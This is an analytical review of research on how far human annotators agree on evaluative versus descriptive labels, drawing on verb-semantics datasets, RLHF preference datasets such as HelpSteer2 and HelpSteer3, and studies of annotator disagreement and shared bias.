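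The effect on the theme is a better test, because both positive and negative verbs were fairly common. Random answers at those rates would have conflicted on about 20% of pairs, but the workers conflicted on only 5.4%. This calculation is rough, since individual answers will have been less neutral than the averages. This was the closest thing to an evaluative question, and people mostly agreed about whether an event's effect was good or bad but disagreed about whether it was good or bad enough to count. That resembles a disagreement about how big a dog must be to count as large more than a clash of values.

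### How much context explains

The fifteen answers for each verb came from several different sentences. Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov (2019), in *Contextual Affective Analysis*, noticed that this could make workers appear to disagree when they did not. One worker may think well of a hero who deserves praise, and another may think badly of a boy who deserves punishment. If both answers are combined under "deserve", they count as a disagreement, although the two workers might have agreed about each sentence.

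Field and colleagues recalculated alpha from the same answers, treating each sentence as a separate item. Alpha rose from 0.20 to 0.34 for the writer's view of the theme and from 0.28 to 0.40 for the writer's view of the agent.

The paper reports that agreement rose by more than 40% for each question, which is correct but makes the effect look larger than it is. The ratio of observed to expected disagreement fell from 0.80 to 0.66 for the theme and from 0.72 to 0.60 for the agent. Mixing up the sentences therefore accounted for only about a sixth of the disagreement, and the rest was between people who had read the same three words.

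Three words may give annotators too little context. In *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia*, Park, Yan and colleagues (2020) instead used phrases from real newspaper articles in English, Russian and Spanish. For each language they took 300 common verbs in three contexts each, and three annotators judged each context. In English, alpha for the writer's sentiment was 0.20 towards the subject and 0.22 towards the object, which is no better than the figures from the generic sentences and worse than the recalculated ones. This was after the researchers had removed the 14.4% of workers who disagreed with others most often, which should have raised agreement.

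The two projects used different verbs, workers and sentences, so it would be rash to conclude that real sentences reduce agreement. News sentences may also introduce complications that "the hero deserves praise" lacks. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people would agree about sentiment if they had a real sentence to read.

### Sentiment, power and agency

Park and colleagues also asked two questions that are less about good and bad. One was whether the subject has more, less or equal power compared with the object, and the other was whether the subject has low, moderate or high *agency*, meaning roughly how active and in control the subject is. In "The firefighter rescued the boy", the firefighter has more power than the boy and a good deal of agency. Together with sentiment, these questions correspond to three dimensions that psychologists have long used to describe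 the emotional meaning of words: how good, how strong and how active something is.

The items and the coefficient were the same for all the questions, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons available.

| Alpha | Sentiment towards the subject | Sentiment towards the object | Power | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Russian | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
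| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Agreement on sentiment was not clearly lower than agreement on power or agency. The average of the two sentiment columns is slightly above agency in every language. It is below power in English, equal to it in Russian and slightly above it in Spanish. Agreement on agency was low even though annotators received the most help with it. The translators could not find a single Russian word for agency, so the researchers gave annotators three preparatory questions first and paid more for the task. The small differences mean little without confidence intervals, but there is no sign here that positive and negative are especially hard to agree on.

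Sentiment was also the least sensitive to context in English and Russian, though in Spanish power was less sensitive. When Park and colleagues replaced the label for each English context with the verb's average across contexts, the label changed in 31.1% of cases for agency and 29.2% for power, but in only 18.5% and 20.2% for the two kinds of sentiment. Sentiment labels also matched more often between languages. The English label for a verb differed from the Russian one in 51.2% of cases for agency and 37.6% for power, compared with 21.6% and 30.4% for sentiment. Part of this may reflect how many verbs were neutral on each question, since labels are more likely to match when many of them are neutral.

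Park and colleagues asked annotators how the writer feels, but not whether they approved of the rescue themselves. The table shows that people can read someone else's sentiment about as reliably as they can read power or agency, which is not very reliably. It can't show how reliably they would make evaluations of their own.

### Why 0.74 and 0.25 cannot be compared

*POQue* (Vallurupalli, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of questions about how short stories turn out for the people in them, reports a high weighted kappa of 0.74 for types of change, physical and otherwise. This figure and the 0.25 from Connotation Frames measure agreement on different activities, so the gap between them is not strong evidence that descriptive questions are far more reliable.

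One of the stories is about the Brofmans, a couple in Argentina who may lose their house and the $32,000 they have paid for it. A crowd worker wrote a short summary of the story and its ending, then marked what kinds of change the ending would bring. The choices were existence, feeling, location, possession, some other change, or no change. The worker marked possession and location.

Usually two workers labelled each story, but one considered a participant as the cause of the changes and the other considered a participant as the person affected by them. They answered different questions, so their answers could not show how often two people independently mark the same changes.

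The kappa of 0.74 comes from a later check, in which three other workers rated on a five-point scale whether the changes marked in 1,545 finished annotations were consistent with the story. It is much easier to agree on this than on which changes to mark. For example, two people who disagree about whether losing a home is also a change in feeling would mark different changes if they started from scratch. If they were shown "possession" and "location" as the marked changes, both might well choose "somewhat agree".

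Other differences support the same conclusion. The weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on the scale, while the Connotation Frames workers chose between categories. The researchers had also checked each worker's first 10 to 30 annotations, given feedback and dropped 26 workers, so the raters were looking at fairly careful work. "Feeling" is on the list of changes, so even the subject matter isn't purely physical.

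The check is somewhat like preference labelling, since a rater reads an answer and judges how good it is, but the standard is factual. In the same three-person checks, agreement was 0.81 on whether a summary was valid and 0.77 on whether the listed events mattered to the ending. If anything, these figures suggest that people can agree quite well about the quality of an answer when they have a definite text to compare it with. They don't measure whether the same people would agree on what changed if they had to work it out for themselves.

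### Three explanations for the gap

VerbCorner is the only one of these projects with a clear gap in agreement between evaluation and physical change. This could be because evaluation is inherently unreliable, because people agree on what they could in principle see and disagree on what they have to infer, or because annotators lacked the context they needed.

The order of the VerbCorner questions fits fairly well with how visible each property is. Contact, physical change and change of location are at the top, mental states are lower, and goodness, which is not visible, is at the bottom. Force is near the bottom of the descriptive questions, and it is less visible than contact because a sentence may describe a movement without making clear who pushed.

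People who see the same event can still disagree about how to describe it. In *Do Trajectories Encode Verb Meaning?* (2022), workers chose verbs for short clips of motion. They agreed more on "fall", "drop" and "bounce" than on "turn", "spin", "tip", "flip", "start" and "stop". The average clip had four different verbs that were each chosen by at least three workers. Workers could all see an object rotate, but the clips did not define the boundary between "tip" and "flip".

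More text doesn't guarantee agreement either. For a study of news coverage of the #MeToo movement, Field and colleagues asked two annotators to read 30 articles and rank the people and organisations in them by power. The annotators found this difficult even with whole articles to go on. One consistently ranked abstract entities such as *The New York Times* as powerful, and the other consistently ranked them as weak. Even after the researchers discarded every case where the two rankings were more than two points apart on a seven-point scale, the correlation among the remaining 81 was only 0.55. More articles would not have helped, because the annotators seem to have disagreed about whether a newspaper has power in the relevant sense.

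Agreement seems to depend most on whether the item and the wording of the question together determine an answer. "Break" determines the answer to a question about physical change even when its object is a nonsense noun such as "dax". A clip doesn't determine the choice between "tip" and "flip", and an article doesn't determine whether a newspaper can be powerful. If so, evaluation did badly in VerbCorner at least partly because the nonsense nouns left the answer open. This would also explain the pattern in Connotation Frames, where workers agreed on the direction of an effect but had no rule for when it was too slight to count.

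Evaluation may still pose an extra difficulty, because an agreed definition can settle whether newspapers count as powerful but not whether a broken heirloom is bad.

The existing data can't show how large that extra difficulty is, but a modest change to VerbCorner could. Researchers would replace the nonsense words with real ones, add a sentence about what each person in the story wanted, and randomly assign volunteers to the question about physical change or the question about goodness. If agreement on goodness rose to about the level of agreement on physical change, missing context would explain most of the gap. If volunteers knew that the aunt was relieved and still disagreed about the vase, their disagreement would be about values.

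## Agreement on AI outputs: overall preference and named attributes

The VerbCorner volunteers judged events involving made-up things called daxes and blickets. Annotators who compare AI outputs see a real request and complete responses, so missing context should cause less of their disagreement. They still disagree a good deal. Published agreement scores vary widely, partly because some projects measure agreement before discarding disputed items and others after.

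### Choosing the better summary

In an early RLHF project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). They paid people to compare two summaries of the same post and say, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better. To calculate agreement, the researchers counted only which summary each person preferred, not how confident they were, and left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent. Leaving these out probably raises the agreement rate, because people are more likely to disagree about a pair that one of them can barely tell apart.

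| People compared | Summaries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | Training data | 72% |
| Labeler and researcher | Training data | 73% (±3) |
| Labeler and researcher | Written by one small model | 77% (±2) |
| Two researchers | Written by one small model | 73% (±4) |

A single labeler matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44 because random choices would match half the time. Where enough labelers had judged the same pair, the most common answer among three of them matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time. But the project usually collected only one label per pair to cover more pairs, so the 72% figure applies to most of the training data.

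Selection probably explains some of why labelers agreed with researchers at least as often as researchers agreed with each other. During training, labelers learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and the project kept only those who agreed with the researchers often enough. The researchers did not screen one another. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) treats the 73% as a reason to doubt that researchers' choices are a good standard for judging labelers.

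Agreement also depended heavily on which summaries people were comparing. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same fully trained model, and about 80% when one was written by a person. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. One researcher may have pointed out an error the other had missed, or one may simply have given way, but in either case few of these disagreements can have reflected firm convictions about what makes a summary good.

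There is indirect evidence of similar disagreement in Anthropic's early helpfulness data. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) observe in *HelpSteer2* that reward models trained on that data, or on the Reddit summaries, predict no more than 70% of the held-out labels from the same dataset. They suspect unchecked annotation errors. But two labelers agree only 72% of the time on the Reddit data, so ordinary differences of opinion could limit accuracy to about the same level.

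### How filtering raises the score

Reported agreement is much higher in more recent datasets. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses and chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (3). They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie, a rule meant to discourage noncommittal answers. Three to five people judged each pair.

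The raw answers had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Kappa reached 0.878 after they also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, such as a pair scored −1, −1 and 1.

The 0.843 is weak evidence of agreement, because filtering can produce nearly the same kappa from random answers. If three people choose among the six options at random, their kappa is zero. If a researcher then discards every pair on which their answers are more than two points apart, 28% of the pairs remain, and kappa on those pairs is about 0.83. On most of the remaining pairs, all three people happen to favour the same response, so their answers are close together on each pair but vary widely between pairs, which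 produces a high kappa.

The real annotators clearly weren't guessing, because their raw kappa was well above zero and the filter removed only a tenth of the pairs. But the filtered score is weak evidence of how well they agreed.

The filter also cannot remove a pair with five valid answers. Annotators cannot call a tie, so at least three of the five must favour the same response. Scores for either response run only from 1 to 3, so those three answers are always within two points of each other. When the annotators split three to two, the filter keeps the pair and may discard both dissenting answers.

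Wang and colleagues used the same procedure for a newer and larger dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared responses to general, scientific, programming and non-English requests. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the scientific requests and work experience in software engineering for the programming requests. The weighted kappa across all 40,476 pairs is 0.890. The researchers attribute this agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering, but the random example suggests that filtering alone could produce most of it. They say that large disagreement may mean a task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important. The filter does not distinguish these cases, so it removes real differences of opinion along with mistakes.

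### Five ratings of the same response

HelpSteer2 allows a closer comparison because its annotators rated the same responses on several attributes. In its predecessor, *HelpSteer* (2023), a single annotator rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues kept these attributes for HelpSteer2 but hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States and had at least three rate each response. The final dataset contains 21,362 responses.

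| Weighted kappa | First collection | After improvements | Final data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Helpfulness is evaluative, because the guidelines describe it as an overall quality rating. Correctness is mixed, because it covers both factual accuracy and whether the response includes everything it needs to. Coherence is mostly evaluative, since it measures how clear and consistent the response is. Complexity and verbosity are the most descriptive of the five, because neither end of their scales is better than the other. Complexity runs from words a child could follow to the language of a professional, and verbosity runs from brief to long-winded.

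On these figures, people agree more about whether a response is helpful than about whether it is wordy, which is the reverse of the VerbCorner result. We need to rule out several less interesting explanations before concluding that evaluative questions are more reliable than descriptive ones.

In the last step, the researchers filtered the data on helpfulness by discarding both responses to a prompt if the annotators' helpfulness ratings for either one differed by more than two points. This naturally raised the kappa for helpfulness, by 0.085. The kappa for correctness, which closely tracks helpfulness, rose by 0.078, while those for complexity and verbosity rose by only about 0.01 each.

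But agreement on helpfulness was already 0.17 higher than on complexity and 0.12 higher than on verbosity in the first collection. These gaps were about half as large as in the final data, where they were 0.36 and 0.24.

The large gains in the middle column might come from clearer instructions, from discarding annotations that disagreed, or from both. The researchers and their vendor, Scale AI, clarified difficult cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when a request is unclear and whether coherence covers earlier turns in the conversation. At the same stage, they kept only the three annotations that agreed most, and the vendor removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others. Across the whole project, the vendor and the researchers discarded about half of all annotations. The table doesn't show how much each change contributed to the rise in helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706.

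### A gap of less than a point

The spread of the ratings explains more, because kappa falls when items hardly differ, even if annotators are just as careful, as with the batch of uniformly good responses described earlier. HelpSteer2's responses varied a lot in helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 1.27, but much less in complexity (0.70) and verbosity (0.76). They varied least in coherence, where the average was 3.64 out of 4.

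The published figures are enough to estimate how far apart two annotators typically were, in points on the scale. With quadratic weights, the average squared gap between two people's ratings is roughly

$$2s^2(1-\kappa)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. For helpfulness, this is 2 × 1.27² × 0.209, or about 0.67, and its square root gives a typical gap of 0.82 points. This assumes that the published standard deviations describe single ratings. If they describe averages of three annotators, single ratings were more spread out, and the gaps are somewhat larger.

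| | Weighted kappa | Standard deviation | Typical gap, if single ratings | Typical gap, if averages of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.791 | 1.27 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Correctness | 0.793 | 1.27 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Coherence | 0.428 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Complexity | 0.427 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.548 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

On either assumption, two annotators were a little less than a point apart on every attribute, despite the large differences in kappa. Helpfulness has a much higher kappa because a gap of that size matters less when responses range from useless to excellent.

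Agreement was noticeably lower in one subset of HelpSteer3-Preference, the non-English requests, where kappa was 0.857, compared with 0.896 for general requests. The same calculation accounts for the difference, because the typical gap between two annotators was a little under one point in both subsets, but preferences on the non-English requests were less spread out. Wang and colleagues suggest that a different vendor supplied the multilingual annotators, who may have been more inclined to choose "slightly better".

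However, a vague scale can cause a narrow spread of ratings. Annotators who are unsure what the ends of a complexity scale mean may stay near the middle. HelpSteer2's guidelines give some reason to suspect this.

### What counts as wordy

Wang and colleagues told annotators to judge verbosity against what the user would expect. Annotators therefore have to decide how much the user wanted to read, and could rate one of two equally long responses as verbose and the other as succinct. In one example from the guidelines, the user asks whether a paragraph about a song contains any religious comments, "Yes or No". The answer "No" gets a verbosity of 0, while the eight-word answer "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets a 2, or average length.

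For complexity, annotators instead have to guess whether a typical person who has finished high school would understand the response, or whether only someone studying the subject at university could have written it. Another example in the guidelines is a list of tips for eczema, such as taking short, lukewarm baths and wearing cotton next to the skin. It gets the top complexity score, which the guidelines reserve for specialist language that some readers may not understand at all. Although the list mentions hydrocortisone and calamine, a sensible annotator could easily have given it a 1 or a 2.

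Both attributes are descriptive, but their scales require a lot of judgment. As with "large" for a dog, annotators would agree more if someone fixed the cut-offs. Annotators had more help with correctness, because they could tick boxes for incorrect information, irrelevant information, missing information or a false premise in the request, which directed their attention to particular faults.

The high agreement scores for helpfulness and correctness may also be largely one result, since the two ratings have a correlation of 0.943 across responses. The same people rated both attributes, so one judgement may have influenced the other. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that, because almost all the responses were coherent, helpfulness depended mainly on factual accuracy. If they are right, annotators agreed about helpfulness, an evaluative question, largely because they could settle it by checking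 facts.

The preference labels from *HelpSteer2-Preference* also agree closely with these ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in the two responses' helpfulness scores. But annotators rated the responses before choosing between them, and many presumably wanted their choice to match the ratings they had just given. Even so, they had a consistent favourite in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so the preferences recorded finer distinctions than the ratings.

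### Speed, stride and humanness

In *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots whose movement style users can adjust. Crowd workers watched pairs of videos about three seconds long and decided which robot showed more of each attribute, or that the two were equal. A computer could measure some of these attributes exactly. For a two-legged robot called Walker, the attributes were speed, torso height, stride length, preference for the left leg, and "humanness", meaning how closely the robot moved like a person.

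Every worker labelled different videos in the main data collection, so the researchers could not compare the workers' labels. They invited some workers back, and three agreed to label the same 100 randomly chosen pairs.

| All three gave the same answer | Speed | Torso height | Stride length | Leg preference | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 84% | 77% | 81% | 79% | 72% |
| Without "equal" answers | 99% | 91% | 93% | 97% | 86% |

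Humanness has the lowest agreement in both rows. Dong and colleagues say this is because humanness is abstract and people judge it by different criteria. They say agreement on the other attributes is high because those attributes are simple and the instructions were detailed.

The difference between humanness and the other attributes is uncertain. With 100 pairs, the 72% for humanness has a margin of error of about nine points, so it may not differ from the 77% for torso height. Requiring all three people to agree is also strict. When every answer is "left" or "right", two of the three people still agree even if the group is not unanimous, so 86% unanimity means that two people picked at random agreed about 91% of the time. The comparable figure for labelers in the Reddit project, which also left out indifferent answers, was 72%. Three seconds of walking is presumably much easier to compare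 than two summaries, and even the worst attribute in AlignDiff was fairly reliable.

Most of the disagreement was about when two robots were equal. In the main data collection, workers' answers matched the physics simulator's true values for speed and torso height about 85% of the time, and 97% and 98% of the time when "equal" answers were excluded. Workers could nearly always see which robot was faster, but they disagreed about how small a difference had to be to count as equal. Similarly, in Connotation Frames, people mostly agreed on the direction of an effect but not on whether it was strong enough to matter.

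Humanness labels were also fairly easy to learn from. A model trained on 3,200 of the workers' labels correctly predicted 87.6% of held-out humanness labels, compared with 83.0% for stride length and 82.4% for leg preference. With only 800 labels, its accuracy on humanness fell to 79.3%, while its accuracy on the other attributes hardly changed. A model might find leg preference hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the workers, but the higher accuracy on humanness with 3,200 labels would still be surprising if those labels were much noisier than the rest.

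AlignDiff is weak evidence against evaluative labels, because humanness isn't really an evaluative attribute. It describes how closely a robot's movement resembles a human's, and somebody could think a robot very human and still dislike it. The instructions blurred this a little by telling workers to give a robot a lower humanness score if it fell or shook, but they included the same rule for stride length. Humanness differs from the other attributes because nobody can measure it the way they can measure speed.

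### Seven qualities of a product summary

Researchers have long asked people to rate several qualities of automatic summaries separately, as in SummEval, a collection of expert ratings published by Fabbri and colleagues in 2021. Attri, Attri and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization*, followed SummEval in having experts rate summaries in two rounds. Fourteen language models each summarised the specifications and customer reviews of 50 products. Three students with experience of this kind of summary scored each summary from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

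| Krippendorff's alpha | First round | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Aspect coverage | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Fluency | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Coherence | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Sentiment consistency | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Specificity | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The first column is more useful because alpha was almost certain to rise in the second round, when the raters discussed every score gap of two or more points until it was one point or less.

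The two highest-scoring qualities, faithfulness and coverage, are largely descriptive. A rater can check a summary's faithfulness against the product information and its coverage against the main points in the reviews. But the two lowest-scoring qualities are also fairly descriptive, since they concern whether the summary's sentiment matches that of the reviews and how much detail it gives. Fluency, relevance and coherence, which are closer to judgements of quality, are in between. Attri and colleagues say faithfulness scored high because raters could verify it, and that coherence and specificity scored low in the first round partly because judging a narrative is subjective.

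The spread of scores explains this order less neatly than it explains HelpSteer2's. Specificity had the lowest alpha even though the models differed noticeably on it, with average scores from 2.70 to 3.81. For fluency, 12 of the 14 models had nearly perfect averages, between 4.91 and 4.98. Alpha for fluency was probably as high as 0.73 because the other two models were noticeably worse, at 4.66 and 4.02. Without them, it might well have fallen below those for the other attributes.

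All three raters were men aged 24 to 32 who worked or studied in the same specialty. Their ideas about what makes a good summary may have been more alike than those of a more varied group, which would raise agreement most on the evaluative qualities.

### Evaluative labels as a class

These comparisons do not show that either evaluative or descriptive labels are generally more reliable. In HelpSteer2, annotators had a higher kappa for helpfulness than for verbosity, and the summary raters agreed more on fluency than on specificity. However, most of helpfulness's advantage in HelpSteer2 comes from the wide range of responses and from filtering that favoured it.

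Whether annotators can check their answers against something seems to predict agreement better than whether the question is evaluative. They can check a summary's faithfulness against the product information and see a robot's speed on the screen, but they have no similar reference for how much detail makes a summary specific or what level of schooling a sentence requires. This fits the earlier finding that people agree when the item and the wording of the question together determine an answer. Helpfulness may fit too, if annotators mostly judged it by looking for errors. Agreement should then be lower for requests such as jokes or stories, where there are fewer facts to get wrong.

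HelpSteer3-Preference might have tested that prediction, because answers about science and programming are easier to check than many answers to general requests. Its kappas were 0.894 for science, 0.897 for programming and 0.896 for general requests. These similar figures are only weak evidence against the prediction, because they come from filtered data, and the filter raises the kappa of even random ratings to about 0.83. The filter could have removed any real difference between the three subjects, so kappas from the unfiltered data would be far more informative.

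HelpSteer2's unfiltered scores suggest that overall preference labels aren't especially unreliable. Their raw kappa of 0.489 is slightly higher than the first-collection kappas for helpfulness and correctness, and well above those for verbosity, complexity and coherence. The exact ranking means little because the scales and the spread of answers differ. But a developer who replaced "Which response is better?" with "How verbose is this response?" would have no reason to expect more agreement unless the instructions also said how many words are too many.

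## Why annotators disagree

Annotators may disagree about whether a response is too verbose because the cut-off is unclear, because someone skimmed the response, or because their tastes differ. These causes need different remedies. A word limit would make the cut-off clear, but an annotator who skimmed could still misjudge the length, and one who likes long answers could apply the limit without agreeing with it. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of careless mistakes but doesn't resolve differences in taste.

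### From reading to clicking

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. Picking the better response takes an annotator several steps, and two careful people can disagree at most of them.

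An annotator judging which of two responses is better may skim a long one and miss a mistake. This can also happen with descriptive questions, although checking whether a response mentions price takes less reading than comparing two responses overall.

An annotator asked which response is better has to choose a standard. She could pick the response she would want herself, the one most people would want, or the one that best fits the developer's guidelines. A descriptive question can also leave the standard open, as when annotators have to guess whose feelings a sentence is about, but its wording usually narrows the choice much more than the word "better" does.

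An annotator choosing between a long response that is more informative and a short one that is quicker to read has to weigh one quality against the other. Questions about a single feature avoid this, but some descriptive labels still require it. For example, HelpSteer2's correctness rating left annotators to decide how much a missing detail should count.

If the form offers "slightly better" or "tie", each annotator has to decide how big an advantage must be to count. Descriptive questions have the same problem. People who compared walking robots could see which one was faster but still disagreed about when two speeds were equal. Annotators may also click the wrong button. This can happen with both evaluative and descriptive questions, but the mistake is easier to catch when someone can check the answer against the text.

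Evaluative questions leave annotators more room to vary, mainly in which standard they choose and how they weigh different considerations, but that room alone doesn't explain why two annotators answer differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces it to the items, the task and the annotators, and separately distinguishes random from systematic variation. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), a study of how annotators explain the outcomes of legal cases, summarises earlier lists of causes that also include errors and changes in a person's state of mind over time.

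Five influences on preference labels seem worth separating: lapses, ambiguous items, different standards or values, preferences that annotators make up on the spot, and biases that most annotators share. Shared biases make annotators agree, so anyone who looks only at disagreements will miss them.

### Lapses and ambiguous items

Some disagreement comes from lapses, where an annotator would have answered differently if she had paid attention. Ghafouri and colleagues found a probable case in which one person twice rated a response that only repeated the user's prompt. She gave it 1 out of 100 on one occasion and 47 on the other, when she presumably hadn't read it properly.

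An ambiguous item has more than one reasonable reading. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user types "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response describes itself as a robust server that performs well, and the other prints a command prompt, as a real server would. Annotators who disagree about these responses may have understood the request differently.

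Ambiguity also makes descriptive questions harder. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveys language models using two sets of short moral scenarios. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, as when a driver can wait for a pedestrian or run into him. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, neither action is clearly better, as when someone could freeze the account of a friend who is about to gamble away all his money. Three annotators judged which moral rules each action broke by answering questions such as whether it directly results in a death or intentionally restricts someone's freedom. All three agreed on 83.21% of these labels for the low-ambiguity scenarios and 69.79% for the high-ambiguity ones.

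These questions are mostly descriptive, so the 13-point drop in agreement suggests that when a choice is hard, people disagree more about how to describe each action, not only about which action is right. The comparison is confounded, though, because only the instructions for the high-ambiguity scenarios mentioned the answer "Unsure", which gave those annotators another way to disagree.

Annotators of the low-ambiguity scenarios also answered an evaluative question, whether one action was clearly preferable, and their answers were unanimous 90.01% of the time. Scherrer and colleagues had already used the same question to remove scenarios without a clear favourite, so high agreement on the rest was almost guaranteed. The result therefore doesn't show that annotators agree more on the evaluative question than on the descriptive ones.

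### Different standards and values

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. MultiPref has 10,000 response pairs, each labelled by four annotators. They counted a pair as divergent if annotators favoured different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, 24% of pairs were divergent, compared with 39% in MultiPref. They then read samples of these pairs and noted what seemed to divide the annotators, allowing for more than one cause per pair.

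| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

The paper concludes that most disagreements come from individual tastes, not annotators' errors. The table partly supports this, since errors in a response played a role in at most a quarter of the divergent pairs, and even in those pairs some annotators may have noticed the error and thought it minor.

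The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses and could not ask the annotators. Two chatbot responses often differ in length, so verbosity is nearly always a possible explanation. Three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The analysis also can't distinguish an annotator who always prefers short answers from one who happened to prefer a short answer on that occasion.

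Patterns across groups of annotators are better evidence of lasting differences, because random mistakes wouldn't correlate with who the annotators are. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation and cites several such patterns. In one, annotators were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group. In another, men's judgements of how safe a street looked failed to capture the risks that women experience there. Even a label that sounds fairly descriptive, like "safe", can therefore depend on who would be walking down the street.

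### Preferences made up on the spot

An annotator may also have no view until asked for one. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research for this point. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many had no opinion to measure. People answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes a great deal when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

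In other cases, people have relevant considerations but form a preference from them only when asked. The wording can affect which considerations come to mind, so people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a chatbot annotator who rated a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54. The reply can seem balanced or evasive, and the score probably depended on which impression the annotator had first.

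Annotators seem much more likely to make up an answer to an evaluative question than to a descriptive one. An annotator who hasn't thought about whether a vase broke can reread the sentence, but she can't look up which of two greetings she prefers. Project rules can make the problem worse. HelpSteer2's preference task doesn't allow ties, so an annotator with no preference has to invent one.

### Confident wording and missed errors

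*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) shows that annotators share a bias when judging whether a response contains a factual error, which is a plainly descriptive question.

Researchers had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers then marked each response for several kinds of error. Because a change of tone might change how many errors a model really makes, the researchers also carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

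The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. This gap was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones. The workers reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Combining several workers' labels for each response didn't remove the effect.

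The researchers knew their hypothesis when they did the checking and could hardly overlook a response's tone, which might have exaggerated the effect somewhat. They therefore describe their labels as a useful estimate, not as strictly unbiased.

Descriptive labels can also be unreliable because an annotator's overall opinion of a response can affect their answer to a yes-or-no question about errors. In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a response that belonged to a different request. The instructions said to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but workers still marked more factual errors in these responses. They had apparently decided that the response was bad and then found fault with its facts.

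These problems were hard to see from the agreement scores. Gwet's AC1 for factual errors was 0.64, which the researchers call good. It was 0.94 for whether the model had refused to answer, probably in part because refusals were rare.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Confident responses may have been better on average, so this doesn't prove that tone swayed the ratings. But Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses people rated about as highly. Hosking and colleagues treat that as preliminary evidence that training on human preferences rewards confidence.

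Working conditions can produce false agreement too. Munir and colleagues cite studies in which workers who saw a plausible machine-made label tended to confirm it, since disagreeing takes more effort. They also describe workers who give the answer they think the client wants, because they could lose money by being honest.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeated labelling can separate some of these causes. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) combines agreement between annotators with each annotator's consistency over time.

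| | People disagree with each other | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Each person is consistent | Different but possibly valid perspectives | Straightforward item and good data |
| Each person is inconsistent | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work | Systematic errors, or values that changed over time |

Annotators with different standards belong in the top left of the table. Lapses and made-up preferences both belong in the bottom left, so repeating the test can't show which is which. Ambiguous items can end up in either row, because an annotator who always takes "pretend you are a server" literally will be consistent. A lasting shared bias falls in the top right, among the good data. If workers miss the same confident falsehood both times, only an outside check like the one Hosking and colleagues made can reveal it.

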